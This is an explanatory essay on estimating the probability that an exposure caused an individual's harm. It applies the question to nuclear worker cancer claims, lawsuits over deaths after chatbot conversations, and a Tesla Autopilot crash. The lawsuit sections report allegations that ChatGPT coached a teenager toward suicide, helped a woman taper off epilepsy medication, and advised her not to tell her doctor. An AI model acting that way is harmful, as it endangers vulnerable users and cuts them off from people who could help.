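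Suppose a company runs such a test of the dosing assistant. In the group without it, 15 in 1,000 people overdose. In the free-choice group, half the people use the assistant, and 30 in 1,000 of them overdose, compared with 18 in 1,000 of those who decline it. RR in the free-choice group is 1.67, which alone would give a PN of 0.4. But the people who declined the assistant overdosed more often than the 15 in 1,000 expected without it, so its users must have been at lower risk to begin with. The correction adds (0.018 − 0.015)/0.015 = 0.2, so the lower bound on PN is 0.6.

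The company, or a plaintiff who obtained its data, would need a very large test to rely on that figure in court. With 30,000 people in each of the two groups, the 95% confidence interval for the lower bound runs from about 0.48 to 0.72, which includes one half. With 60,000 in each, the interval starts just above 0.51.

The calculation also assumes that the assistant affects people the same way whether they choose it or a researcher assigns it to them. Someone who sought it out may trust it more than someone who received it in a test, and may follow bad advice more readily. The company would have to keep the model unchanged during the test, since an update could change the risk. People in the group without the assistant would also have to avoid rival products, or the test would compare the assistant with those products rather than with no assistant.

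## Compensation for nuclear weapons workers with cancer

For more than two decades, the US government has used a computed probability to decide claims from individuals. In 2000 Congress set up a programme for workers who developed cancer after helping to make nuclear weapons. Successful claimants receive $150,000 and medical benefits. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Guidelines for Determining the Probability of Causation* (2002), a regulation also known as 42 CFR Part 81, sets out how to decide these claims. The Department of Labor must pay if it is "at least as likely as not" that radiation at work caused the cancer. This standard is slightly easier to meet than the usual civil one, because a probability of exactly 50% is enough.

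### From a radiation dose to a decision

The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, estimates the radiation dose to the organ where the cancer began, for each year and each type of radiation. The monitoring records have gaps, especially for neutrons in the 1940s and 1950s, and NIOSH fills the gaps with assumptions that favour the claimant. For example, if nobody knows how soluble an inhaled material was, NIOSH picks the solubility that gives the largest dose, according to *Implications of Claimant-Favorable Approaches Used in Dose and Probability of Causation Calculations* (Merwin, Stewart and colleagues, 2008).

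Many of these estimates are deliberately inaccurate. To save time, NIOSH underestimates the dose in claims that are almost certain to succeed anyway, as its parent agency, the CDC, explains. It tends to overestimate the dose in claims that are bound to fail, and makes careful estimates only for claims near the threshold.

The Department of Labor enters the doses into a program called NIOSH-IREP, along with the type of cancer, the claimant's sex, and the years of birth and diagnosis. It adds smoking history for lung cancer and race or ethnicity for skin cancer. *Interactive RadioEpidemiological Program (IREP)* (Kocher, Apostoaei and colleagues, 2008) describes the calculation. For nearly every cancer, the risk model comes from comparing cancer rates among survivors of the 1945 atomic bombings of Japan who received different doses. For most cancers, the excess relative risk (ERR), which is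 the relative risk (RR) minus 1, rises in proportion to the dose, with no safe minimum dose.

The ERR for a given dose also depends on sex and age. For most solid cancers it is 2.3 times as high in women as in men. It usually falls as age at exposure rises from 15 to 30 and as age at diagnosis rises to 50, and stays level beyond those ages. The modellers gave a cancer its own model only if at least 50 survivors with more than a minimal dose had developed it. They pooled rarer cancers, so bone cancer and eye cancer share a model.

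The program then converts the ERR into a probability:

assigned share = ERR / (ERR + 1)

This is equivalent to the attributable fraction, 1 − 1/RR. If a man's ERR is 0.5, his share is 33%. A woman with the same dose would have an ERR of 1.15 and a share of 53%. The regulation calls the result the probability of causation, but some scientists behind the program preferred "assigned share", which avoids confusion with PN.

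Since none of the inputs is exact, the program repeats the calculation 2,000 times. Each time, it draws a new value for every uncertain quantity, including the dose, the risk per unit of dose, the harmfulness of that type of radiation, and the adjustment for differences between Japanese and American cancer rates. Many of the ranges rest on expert judgement. The Department of Labor takes the 99th percentile of the results, which about 20 of the 2,000 exceed, and pays the claim if that value is at least 50%. Congress chose this upper 99% credibility limit to give claimants the benefit of the doubt.

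Near the threshold, a different set of random draws can raise or lower the result by about three percentage points. So if the first result is between 45% and 52%, the department uses the average of 30 further runs with 10,000 draws each. NIOSH was still working on the precision of such results in August 2024, according to CDC's *Probability of Causation (PC) News & Updates*.

### One claim in numbers

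Merwin and colleagues calculate the assigned share for a man born in 1936 who never smoked and who developed lung cancer in 2000. From 1970 to 1979 he received 1 rem a year (10 millisieverts) from medium-energy X-rays or gamma rays. The median simulated ERR is about 0.07, which gives an assigned share of 7%. At the 99th percentile the ERR is 0.60 and the share is 0.60/1.60, or about 38%, so the Department of Labor would reject his claim.

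If his dose over the same years had been 16 rem instead of 10, the 99th percentile for his share would be 50% and he would receive the full payment, though his median share would still be about 12%.

Uncertainty about the dose makes a claim easier to win. If NIOSH knew the man's dose only to within a factor of about three, a central estimate of 7.5 rem would be enough. Weak evidence about the disease can have the same effect. In 2002 HHS set the share for chronic lymphocytic leukaemia at zero because most researchers believed that radiation did not cause it and no risk model existed. HHS (2012) reversed that decision. Its advisory board agreed with NIOSH that the 99% rule justified covering this leukaemia despite limited evidence that radiation causes it.

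Claimants with several cancers have a further advantage, because the department calculates the probability that radiation caused at least one of them. If two cancers have upper limits of 30% and 40%, the combined figure is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6, or 58%, so the claim succeeds even though neither cancer would qualify alone. The formula assumes that the cancers are independent. Some claimants have had more than 100 skin cancers, which may well not be independent, and their claims often succeed even at low doses.

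### Who gets paid

By September 2007, 31.7% of 12,391 claims had succeeded. The rate depended heavily on the type of cancer:

| Cancer | Claims | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Lung | 2,200 | 70.1% |
| Liver | 72 | 48.6% |
| Colon | 573 | 8.4% |
| Prostate and other male genital cancers | 1,871 | 2.7% |
| Ovary | 57 | 0% |

These rows cover people with a single primary cancer. The programme has since grown, and by November 2021 NIOSH had returned about 52,900 cancer claims to the Department of Labor, according to official figures quoted by Cold War Patriots, a workers' group. CDC's *About the Radiation Dose Reconstruction Program* explains that NIOSH re-examines denied claims when a change in its methods might alter the result.

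Merwin and colleagues estimate that radiation caused at most 1% or 2% of these workers' cancers. If so, the great majority of payments go to people whose cancers had other causes. They also argue that there is "essentially no chance" that radiation caused the cancer in a denied claim, but this doesn't follow. The man with 10 rem gets nothing, yet his median share is 7%. If that is right, radiation caused about 7 of every 100 cancers in men like him, and the programme would deny all 100 claims. Merwin and colleagues reply, in effect, that the doses in denied claims are usually overestimated, which would lower that number but not to zero.

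### Cancers that come early

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins raised a more basic objection in the 1980s. They argued that the attributable fraction can understate the probability of causation even if the doses and cancer rates are exactly right, because it includes only the extra cancers among exposed people. Radiation might also bring forward a cancer that would have occurred anyway.

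Suppose that 50 of 1,000 workers would develop a certain cancer without radiation, that radiation makes each of these cancers appear ten years sooner, and that everyone lives to 90:

| Age at diagnosis | Cases without radiation | Cases with radiation | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50s | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 60s | 10 | 20 | about 0.5 |
| 70s | 20 | 20 | about 0 |
| 80s | 20 | 0 | none |
| All ages | 50 | 50 | 0 |

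Radiation adds no cancers over the workers' lifetimes, so the attributable fraction is 0, but all 50 workers lost ten healthy years because of it. Whether radiation was a but-for cause depends on how the harm is described. The probability of necessity (PN) is 0 for every worker if the harm is getting cancer at some point in life, and 1 if the harm is having it at 62 instead of 72.

Lawyers also disagree about this problem. The epidemiology chapter in the US judges' manual, by Green and colleagues, gives earlier onset as a case where an RR of 2 is an unreliable guide to the probability of causation. Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015), a post on a defence lawyer's blog, disputes this, arguing that epidemiologists can calculate the RR separately for different periods after exposure. In another post, Tortini concedes that Greenland's objections may be true but puts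 the burden of proof on whoever raises them.

Calculating the probability separately for each period gives the right answer for only some of the workers in the example. It correctly gives 1 for a worker diagnosed at 55, but about 0 for one diagnosed at 75, because as many people would have developed the cancer in their 70s without radiation. Those would have been different people, but one can't tell that from the rates. One has to know how radiation acts in the body to tell whether it causes a few new cancers or hastens many.

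The government knew of the objection when it wrote the regulation. CDC's *Public Docket for 42 CFR 81 (Probability of Causation)* records a one-page comment from Greenland in October 2001. Its reference list includes an article by Greenland, who calls the practice "a methodologic error that has become a social problem" in the subtitle.

### An agreed share for payment

According to Kocher and colleagues, the scientists who built the original program chose the name "assigned share" because the figure is a property of a group, which the program assigns to one of its members. On this view, nobody has to know whether radiation caused a particular worker's cancer, because the government has agreed to pay the members of any group whose figure is high enough. Germany bases compensation decisions on a similar figure, which *ProZES*, a paper describing the German software, also calls the assigned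 share.

This is a reasonable defence of a payment rule. Workers with the same history get the same answer, and the generous threshold makes up for some of the understatement. The man with 16 rem would be paid on a median share of 12%, so the programme would treat him correctly even if his real PN were above 50%. The threshold does less for people diagnosed in their 70s in the example above, whose share is close to 0. The 99% limit allows for uncertainty about doses and risks, but the computer program does not simulate the possibility that radiation hastens some cancers as well as causing additional ones.

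The defence also fits poorly with the regulation's definition. The text in force in July 2026, eCFR's *Guidelines for Determining Probability of Causation* (2002), defines the figure as the probability "that a cancer was caused by radiation exposure" at work. A court that took this definition literally could treat a share of 12% as strong evidence against a worker. HHS said in 2002 that nobody should use the findings outside the programme, because the dose estimates behind them are not always complete. Greenland and Robins's objection is another reason not to do so, even if every dose estimate were perfect.

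### Applying group data to one worker

An assigned share is based on data about other people's cancers. In *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2018) give three conditions that must hold for such data to support a conclusion about one person. First, among people in the study who match the claimant on what the analyst knows, such as age, sex and smoking history, the exposed and the unexposed must be comparable. Second, the claimant must be comparable with these people. Third, the claimant's exposure must not provide any further information about how he or she would have fared with or without it.

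Suppose a weapons plant gave the jobs with the highest doses to its healthiest workers. Without radiation, a claimant who held one of those jobs would have had a lower risk of cancer than the general population, so a calculation that used the general rate would understate the share due to radiation.

It is also doubtful that the workers are comparable to the survivors in Japan who were studied. The survivors received their dose in an instant, whereas many American workers received theirs over years. HHS acknowledged that some studies had found a raised risk of brain cancer and multiple myeloma from radiation among nuclear weapons workers, though not among the survivors. The program corrects for differences between the two groups, with wide margins of uncertainty, but these corrections are a weaker basis for an estimate than data on similar workers.

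Dawid and colleagues also distinguish the chance of something in a group from an analyst's degree of belief about one member of it. An analyst who is unsure of the group's chance can report a range, as NIOSH-IREP does. To state a belief about one person, the analyst would average over that range. For the man with 10 rem, the average would probably be much closer to the median of 7% than to the 99th percentile of 38%. Nobody needs to believe that 38% is the probability that radiation caused his cancer, because Congress chose the 99th percentile to decide who should lose out if the estimate is wrong.

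### Which group?

Even if all these conditions hold, a claimant belongs to many groups at once, and each can give a different share. Suppose that half the workers at a plant smoke, and that a certain dose raises the number of lung cancers from 50 to 60 per 1,000 workers. The data don't show how the extra cancers divide between smokers and non-smokers. Radiation might add 10 cases per 1,000 in both groups, or it might raise the risk by 20% in both:

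| Group | Cases without radiation | Share if radiation adds 10 cases | Share if radiation raises risk by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never smoked | 5 | 67% | 17% |
| Smokers | 95 | 10% | 17% |
| All workers | 50 | 17% | 17% |

If radiation adds the same number of cases to each group, a non-smoker's share is correctly calculated as 17% using the whole workforce, or 67% using only non-smokers. If radiation instead multiplies the existing risk, smoking does not affect the share. Some commenters on the draft regulation argued for a larger adjustment for smoking, and others argued for none. HHS judged that the best-supported model lies between adding and multiplying, so a non-smoker gets a somewhat higher share than a smoker with the same dose.

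A group that matches the claimant more closely is better in principle, but it requires data that may not exist. Several commenters asked HHS to account for solvents and other carcinogens. HHS declined because researchers had not adequately measured most of those risks, and the Department of Labor would seldom know how much of each substance a worker had been exposed to. The choice of group therefore depends partly on what data are available, and it affects who gets paid.

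### What AI harms lack

Radiation suits this kind of scheme unusually well. A badge can measure the dose, and a given dose of gamma rays has the same effect on the body in 2026 as it had in 1960. The program's modellers used cancer records that cover atomic bomb survivors up to 1987, 42 years after the bombings, and show how risk changes with dose.

Little comparable data exists for AI systems. A company can count a user's messages or hours, but it is far from clear that the risk of any particular harm rises with either, and one dangerous answer may matter more than many harmless ones. Companies also replace their models often, so researchers could not study decades of exposure to a single version. Hilbert (2026) points out in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that no system yet tracks AI harms, which makes every count of them a minimum.

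Borrowing only the 99% rule would not solve the problem. With so little evidence, a simulation that reflected the uncertainty would give a very wide range of possible shares, and the upper limit could pass 50% for almost any applicant. In that case, having used the product and come to harm would almost always be enough to qualify for payment.

The nuclear programme sometimes pays workers without estimating the probability that radiation caused their cancer. Workers in the Special Exposure Cohort, a group defined by law, qualify if they develop one of a list of cancers. HHS can add groups of workers to the cohort when nobody can estimate their doses accurately enough. An AI scheme could similarly presume causation for certain harms, but someone would still have to decide which ones.

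Hilbert cites 42 CFR Part 81 as a precedent for resolving doubt in the claimant's favour, but does not propose copying it for AI. The article argues that the law divides responsibility by rules, not by calculating a precise probability. This makes the programme an odd choice of precedent, because it calculates a probability 2,000 times for each claim, although its payment threshold is a rule.

For harms that involve several AI companies, Hilbert draws on other US schemes. Under the law on cleaning up toxic sites, each contributor is liable for its share unless it shows otherwise. Nuclear operators must pay into a common insurance pool. A tax on every vaccine dose funds compensation for injuries. About 60% of those awards come from settlements, in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury.

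## Deaths after conversations with a chatbot

The nuclear weapons programme pays claims by a rule that Congress wrote, but no such rule covers families who sue over a chatbot, so they must persuade a court that the chatbot caused a particular death. The best-known lawsuits concern suicide. Another, filed in October 2026, concerns a woman who stopped taking her epilepsy medicine. Part of the causal question in that case can be answered with medical data.

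### What the families allege and how the companies answer

In October 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, sued Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to invented characters. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both boys had died by suicide. Carro and Lagnado (2026) write in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* that both had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot and had told it about suicidal thoughts.

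The Raines allege that ChatGPT isolated their son from the people close to him and became his "suicide coach" (complaint summarised in Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). They also allege that the system detected how serious the danger was but did not end the conversation (Arshad, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, 2025).

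OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a November 2025 court filing, reported by Claims Journal (2025), the company said Raine had told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had said people around him ignored his cries for help. In a passage quoted by Futurism, the filing says that his "misuse" of the product caused or contributed to the harm. The family's lawyer replied that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the complaint quoted the chats selectively and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal.

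The Raine case is still at an early stage. In February 2026 a California judge grouped it with similar suits in the order *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court, 2026). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve cases in the group. In August another judge approved the plaintiffs' choice of lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

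In the Florida case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the company argued that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as free speech. The judge rejected that argument at the first stage and let most of the claims proceed. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed in principle to settle, so the case will probably never produce a finding on causation.

The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old from Seattle, filed the epilepsy suit on 27 October 2026. Wan had taken the anti-seizure drug lamotrigine for years. She was having trouble with her memory and speech, had learned that she was losing her job, and asked ChatGPT to help her reduce the dose, according to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026). Her parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule to take her off the drug in about 25 days, and later sped it up. They say that she had seizures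 as the dose fell, that ChatGPT described her symptoms as part of recovery, and that it once advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan. No doctor had recommended stopping, according to the complaint as reported in KIRO 7's *Seattle woman’s family sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT coached her off medication* (2026). She died on 12 February, and the medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP). EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has yet tested the claim that stopping the drug contributed to her death.

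### Two links

Suppose a court compares the chatbot with a safer version of it. The but-for question then has two links. Would the safer version have replied differently at the critical moment? If so, would the person have lived? The probability of necessity (PN) is the product of the two answers:

PN = P(the reply differs) × P(the person survives, given a different reply)

Both probabilities must reflect everything known about the case, including that the person died after the reply they actually received.

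An expert might find that the safer version replies differently in 95% of runs, but only be able to put the chance of survival after such a reply between 0.2 and 0.8. PN is then between 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 and 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, a range in which a family could win or lose its case.

More work on the first link would hardly help the family:

| Chance that the reply differs | PN if survival is 0.2 | PN if survival is 0.8 |
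|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 95% | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| 60% | 0.12 | 0.48 |

Even if the safer version would certainly have replied differently, the range for PN extends both above and below one half. However, a low probability of a different reply can decide the case for the company. If that probability is only 60%, PN is below one half for any probability of survival in that range.

The formula assumes that the choice of version could have affected the outcome only through the reply. Under this assumption, the person would still have died in the 5% of runs where both versions reply alike. But a safer version might also have limited the hours of use in the preceding months or alerted a parent. If such measures could have saved the person in that 5% of runs too, the upper end of the range rises from 0.76 to 0.81.

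The Raines' claim that ChatGPT isolated their son is harder to fit into the formula because it concerns months of conversation. If the court compares ChatGPT with no chatbot at all, the first link drops out of the formula, and the result depends entirely on how he would have fared without ChatGPT.

### Re-running the conversation

To estimate the first link, an expert gives the safer version the logged conversation up to the disputed reply and collects the next reply. Because a language model picks its words partly at random, the expert repeats this many times. A hundred runs are enough for most purposes. If 95 of them differ, for example, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to 98%. The method works only if the expert can restore the model, its settings and everything it had stored about the user.

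Two replies almost never match word for word, so someone has to decide which differences matter. A sensible protocol would set the criteria in advance and have clinicians apply them without knowing which version produced which reply.

OpenAI's claim about the 100 referrals shows why the criteria matter. If ChatGPT had already referred Raine to crisis services that often, one more referral from a safer version would have told him little new. The relevant difference might be that the safer version refused to discuss suicide further or ended the conversation. The earlier referrals did not prevent his death, which is evidence about the second link, but only weak evidence about how he would have responded to a chatbot that stopped talking.

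Researchers have run tests of this kind on single questions. In 2025 Ryan McBain and colleagues asked each of three chatbots 30 questions about suicide, repeating each question 100 times. They did not test conversations with several exchanges, Fortune (2025) reported. This is a serious gap, because OpenAI's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, as the company acknowledged in August 2025. In October 2025 OpenAI tested two versions of its GPT-5 model on a set of difficult conversations about self-harm. The newer version behaved as intended in 91% of them, and the older one in 77%. Neither figure can replace a test on the plaintiff's own log, because a company's test set may contain nothing like it.

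Re-running also works for only one reply at a time. Once the safer version answers differently, the user would have written something else, so the rest of the log no longer applies. An expert could have a second language model play the user, but its replies would be assumptions about how the person who died would have responded, which is what is in dispute.

### Would the person have lived?

Nobody can re-run the second link, so its probability has to be estimated from data on other people. The most obvious figure, the ratio of suicides to people with suicidal thoughts, is misleading. About 12.8 million American adults seriously considered suicide in 2023, according to a government survey, and about 49,000 Americans died by suicide that year, or roughly one death for every 260 people with such thoughts. A plaintiff's expert might conclude from this ratio that the person would almost certainly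 have survived with a better reply.

That would be right only if chance in the imagined world were independent of chance in the real one. The person who died could instead be one of the few who would have died whatever the chatbot wrote. Comparing death rates between people who got the original version and similar people who got the safer one would help.

A trial that counted deaths would need about 170,000 people in each group for a year to detect even a doubling of the suicide rate, because the US rate is about 14 per 100,000 people a year. No ethics committee is likely to approve a trial that gives people in crisis the version of a chatbot that researchers expect to be worse.

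Researchers have therefore measured milder outcomes. In a 2025 trial by Cathy Fang and colleagues, 981 adults used ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigned to type or speak and to have a particular kind of conversation. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end, but participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have used it more. In another 2025 trial, by Michael Heinz and colleagues, 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders either used a chatbot built for therapy or joined a waiting list. Those who used the chatbot improved more.

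The second trial also makes it hard to assume monotonicity in court, because a chatbot that relieves depression may prevent some suicides even if it causes others.

Surveys cover more people but are weaker evidence of cause. Roy Perlis and colleagues surveyed about 21,000 American adults in 2025 and found that those who used AI every day had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. If AI use caused all of that difference, the attributable fraction would be at most about 0.23, but depression might equally lead people to use AI. The survey measured depression, so it provides no estimate of the probability that a chatbot caused a death.

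AI companies have far more data. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its users had conversations in a given week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people. This estimate shows how many people at risk talk to ChatGPT, but not what happened to them afterwards or how many would have been at risk anyway.

A count of deaths among users would not show whether ChatGPT caused any of them. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 1,400 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide in an average week even if it had no effect on anyone. Many of them would have talked to it about their troubles, and some of the logs would be distressing to read.

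A company could get much better evidence by releasing a safer version to a randomly chosen half of its users first. It could then use death records to compare how many users in each half died after showing signs of crisis, which outside researchers cannot do. The company might not want to know the result, and it would need users' consent or some legal authority to match them with death records.

### Prior risk

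OpenAI's point about Raine's history also concerns the second link. An earlier risk of suicide makes it more plausible that he would have died even without ChatGPT. The size of that increase depends on how a chatbot's effect combines with the existing risk, much as the nuclear workers' results depended on how radiation combines with smoking.

A history of suicidal thoughts lowers the attributable fraction if the chatbot adds the same amount to everyone's risk, but makes no difference if the chatbot multiplies everyone's risk by the same factor. The fraction could even be larger among people with such a history if the chatbot is most dangerous to those who are already vulnerable. So a defendant that relies on a person's history needs evidence about its product's effect on people with that history.

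By contrast, the family of Mathias Habib allege in an October 2026 suit that the 15-year-old had no history of mental health problems, and that ChatGPT led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. A police investigation found no family or emotional cause, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), the advocacy group that filed the suit with another law centre. This removes one rival explanation but not all. US health officials found that 54% of people who died by suicide in 27 states in 2015 had no known mental health condition, and very few of them can have been using a chatbot.

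### A drug with a measured effect

In the epilepsy case, the second link depends on whether Wan would have kept taking lamotrigine if ChatGPT had replied differently, and whether she would then have lived.

Only the second part has good data. Philippe Ryvlin and colleagues (2011) pooled 112 randomised trials in which people with treatment-resistant epilepsy added either a new drug or a placebo to their usual medicine. The SUDEP rate was 6.9 per 1,000 people a year on placebo and 0.9 on an effective dose of the added drug. The relative risk (RR) is about 7.7, so PN for the lack of effective treatment is at least 1 − 1/7.7, or 0.87.

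That figure is only approximate for Wan, because it rests on only about 20 deaths and comes from trials that added a drug in people with severe epilepsy, whereas she stopped a drug she had taken for years. Still, the RR is so far above 2 that only a large error would change the conclusion. The seizures that the family describe also support it, since frequent convulsive seizures are the main known risk factor for SUDEP. The medical examiner's finding is weaker evidence than it may seem, because people who take their medicine also die of SUDEP, and the label means that an examiner found no other cause.

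The first part is about what a person would have decided, as in the suicide cases. If the probability that the safer version would have replied differently is 0.95, and the probability that continued treatment would have saved her is 0.87, then PN exceeds one half if the chance that she would have stayed on the drug was above about 0.6. The family therefore need to prove what she would have intended, and the logs may help. WPXI, citing the *New York Times*, reports that she raised concerns about the reduction with ChatGPT at least 158 times, and that it only occasionally told her to talk to doctors. Someone so worried might well have stopped the taper if the chatbot had told her to. OpenAI could respond that she wanted to come off the drug, had a reason to, and kept tapering despite seizures.

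The 158 occasions were not independent chances to save her, because a person who has ignored fifty warnings will probably ignore the next. If each warning had an independent 5% chance of persuading her, the probability that at least one would have worked would be above 99.9%. Because the chances were linked, the true probability could be barely above 5%.

PN again depends on the comparison. Lamotrigine's US label recommends stopping over at least two weeks, so 25 days is not obviously too fast. The family's better argument may be that Wan should not have stopped at all, or not without a doctor watching for seizures. Supervised withdrawal also carries risks. In a British trial published in 1991, 1,013 people who had been free of seizures for at least two years either continued their medicine or slowly gave it up. Within two years, 22% of the group that continued and 41% of the group that withdrew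 had another seizure. If a doctor would have agreed to a slow withdrawal, Wan might have had seizures anyway, so PN would be lower when the comparison is a doctor's care than when it is staying on the drug.

### What the law adds to the but-for test

California courts, which are hearing the Raine and Wan cases, usually ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The state's standard jury instructions define this as "more than a remote or trivial factor", which need not be the only cause. In most cases the instructions also exclude conduct if the same harm would have occurred without it (the but-for test), so OpenAI can argue that Raine would have died anyway. It can't win merely by showing that depression was also a cause.

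In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), California's Supreme Court relaxed the proof of causation required in asbestos cases. Cancer patients could prove their case by showing that a company's product contributed substantially to their total exposure, and so to their risk, without showing which fibres caused the tumour. Families might ask for similar treatment in chatbot cases, arguing that nobody can trace a suicide to one message among thousands. But they would be asking a court to relax proof of specific causation while general causation is still in dispute, whereas asbestos plaintiffs could rely on strong evidence that asbestos causes cancer.

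Even a PN of 0.9 may not make a company liable, because courts have traditionally treated suicide as an intervening act, a free decision that breaks the legal chain between an earlier wrong and the death. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court limited that rule. A negligent defendant can be liable if the wrong produced an uncontrollable impulse, but not if the person understood the act and could have refrained from it. If the defendant intended to cause serious mental distress, the plaintiff need only show that the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. This may be one reason the plaintiffs in the October 2026 suits accuse OpenAI of deliberately aiding and encouraging suicide as well as of negligence.

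The harm must also have been foreseeable to the company. In a Florida suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument looks weaker in suicide cases, because OpenAI itself estimates that more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal intent. But the estimate is from October 2025, six months after Raine died, so his family would need to show what OpenAI knew earlier.

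Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions, and the family filed separate suits over the two deaths. OpenAI asked a federal judge to stop the suit over his death because of the other suit in state court, but the judge refused in April 2026 (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In a passage quoted by the Daily Journal, the judge explained that liability for failing to warn depends on which risks the company knew of, and that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others. PN may also differ between the two deaths, since a safer reply might have prevented the killing but not the suicide.

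This ruling and the one in *Garcia* let claims go forward without deciding whether a chatbot caused a death. Juries have begun to consider similar questions about other products. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. A California law in force since January 2026 stops developers from arguing that an AI system caused a harm autonomously, but they can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

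In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly for claiming without good grounds that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Their complaints cite suicides and dangerous medical advice as examples. But to prove that the company misled parents, a state would not generally have to establish the second link by showing that any particular child would otherwise have lived.

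## A fatal crash with driver assistance switched on

No court has yet decided whether a chatbot caused a death, but in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami decided that Tesla's driver-assistance software had helped to cause a fatal crash. The jury put Tesla's share of the fault at 33%, which is easy to mistake for the probability that the software caused the crash.

### The crash

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home from work along a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. He was using Autopilot, which steers within a lane and controls the car's speed but requires the driver to watch the road. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, McGee dropped his phone during a call to an airline and bent down to pick it up. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the far side. Naibel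 Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, and Dillon Angulo were standing next to the SUV. She died, and he was severely injured.

Much of the evidence counted against McGee. According to CleanTechnica (2025), data from the car showed that he had pressed the accelerator and driven well above the 45 mph he had set on the cruise control. Tesla (2025) said in a post-trial motion that this overrode the cruise control for at least the last 20 seconds before the crash, or about a third of a mile. McGee admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention and braked.

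Other evidence concerned the software. Tesla's instructions told drivers to use Autopilot only on divided highways without cross traffic, but the car let McGee use it on a road with a stop sign. The car gave audible warnings when it classified him as inattentive. If he ignored them, it recorded a "strikeout" and switched Autopilot off, but he could restore it by shifting into park and then back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the day of the crash.

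McGee also testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. Judge Beth Bloom cited this testimony when she sent the case to trial in June 2025 (Stempel, 2025). She ruled that McGee's unsafe driving did not automatically make him solely responsible.

### What would have prevented it?

The plaintiffs named several safeguards that they said would have prevented the crash. Each is a different comparison system, and Tesla had an answer to each:

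| Missing safeguard | How it might have helped | Tesla's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Geofencing, which blocks Autopilot on unsuitable roads | McGee would have been steering for himself | He would have driven recklessly anyway |
| A camera that watches the driver's eyes | It would have warned him to look up | Nothing shows that he would have obeyed |
| Automatic braking for objects outside the lane | The car would have braked for the SUV | No car in 2019 could have stopped in time |
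| A longer lockout after a strikeout | Autopilot would have been off at the junction | This is speculation |

Given McGee's admission, the probability of necessity (PN) for his inattention is close to 1. Contrary to Tesla's argument, this doesn't make him the only cause, because a crash can have several but-for causes. Whether a safeguard would have prevented the crash is a separate question.

For automatic braking, the answer depends mainly on engineering. Tesla said that tests of the most advanced 2019 cars showed that none could have avoided a crash at McGee's speed. Under Florida law, juries must judge a design by the state of the art when the product was made, so a much better car from 2026 is not a fair comparison. If Tesla's tests were sound, PN for the missing automatic braking is near 0. The tests don't apply to the other safeguards, which would have acted on the driver, possibly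 much earlier.

For those safeguards, the answer depends on McGee's behaviour, and his strikeouts help both sides. Someone who had ignored so many warnings might well have ignored one from a camera, which helps Tesla. But a lockout for the rest of the journey would not have relied on his obedience, although he might still have reached for the phone while steering the car himself. Tesla pointed out that he drove the road every week and had always had to brake for that stop sign himself, which makes it harder to believe that he was relying on Autopilot to stop.

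Data on other drivers can help a little. In a 2021 study of 290 occasions when Tesla drivers switched from Autopilot to manual driving, Alberto Morando and colleagues found that drivers looked away from the road more before the switch than after it. This supports the plaintiffs' claim that Autopilot encourages inattention, but drivers choose when to take over, and may do so when the road starts to need more attention. The study can't establish what McGee would have done about his dropped phone if he had been driving manually.

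### Running the crash again

Engineers can examine such questions by simulating the crash. They rebuild the scene from skid marks, photographs, police diagrams and the car's record of its speed and pedal use. They then replace one driver, or the software in one car, and run the scene again, usually with everyone else moving as they did in the real crash. If the collision no longer happens, and the model of the replacement is right, the original driver or software was a but-for cause.

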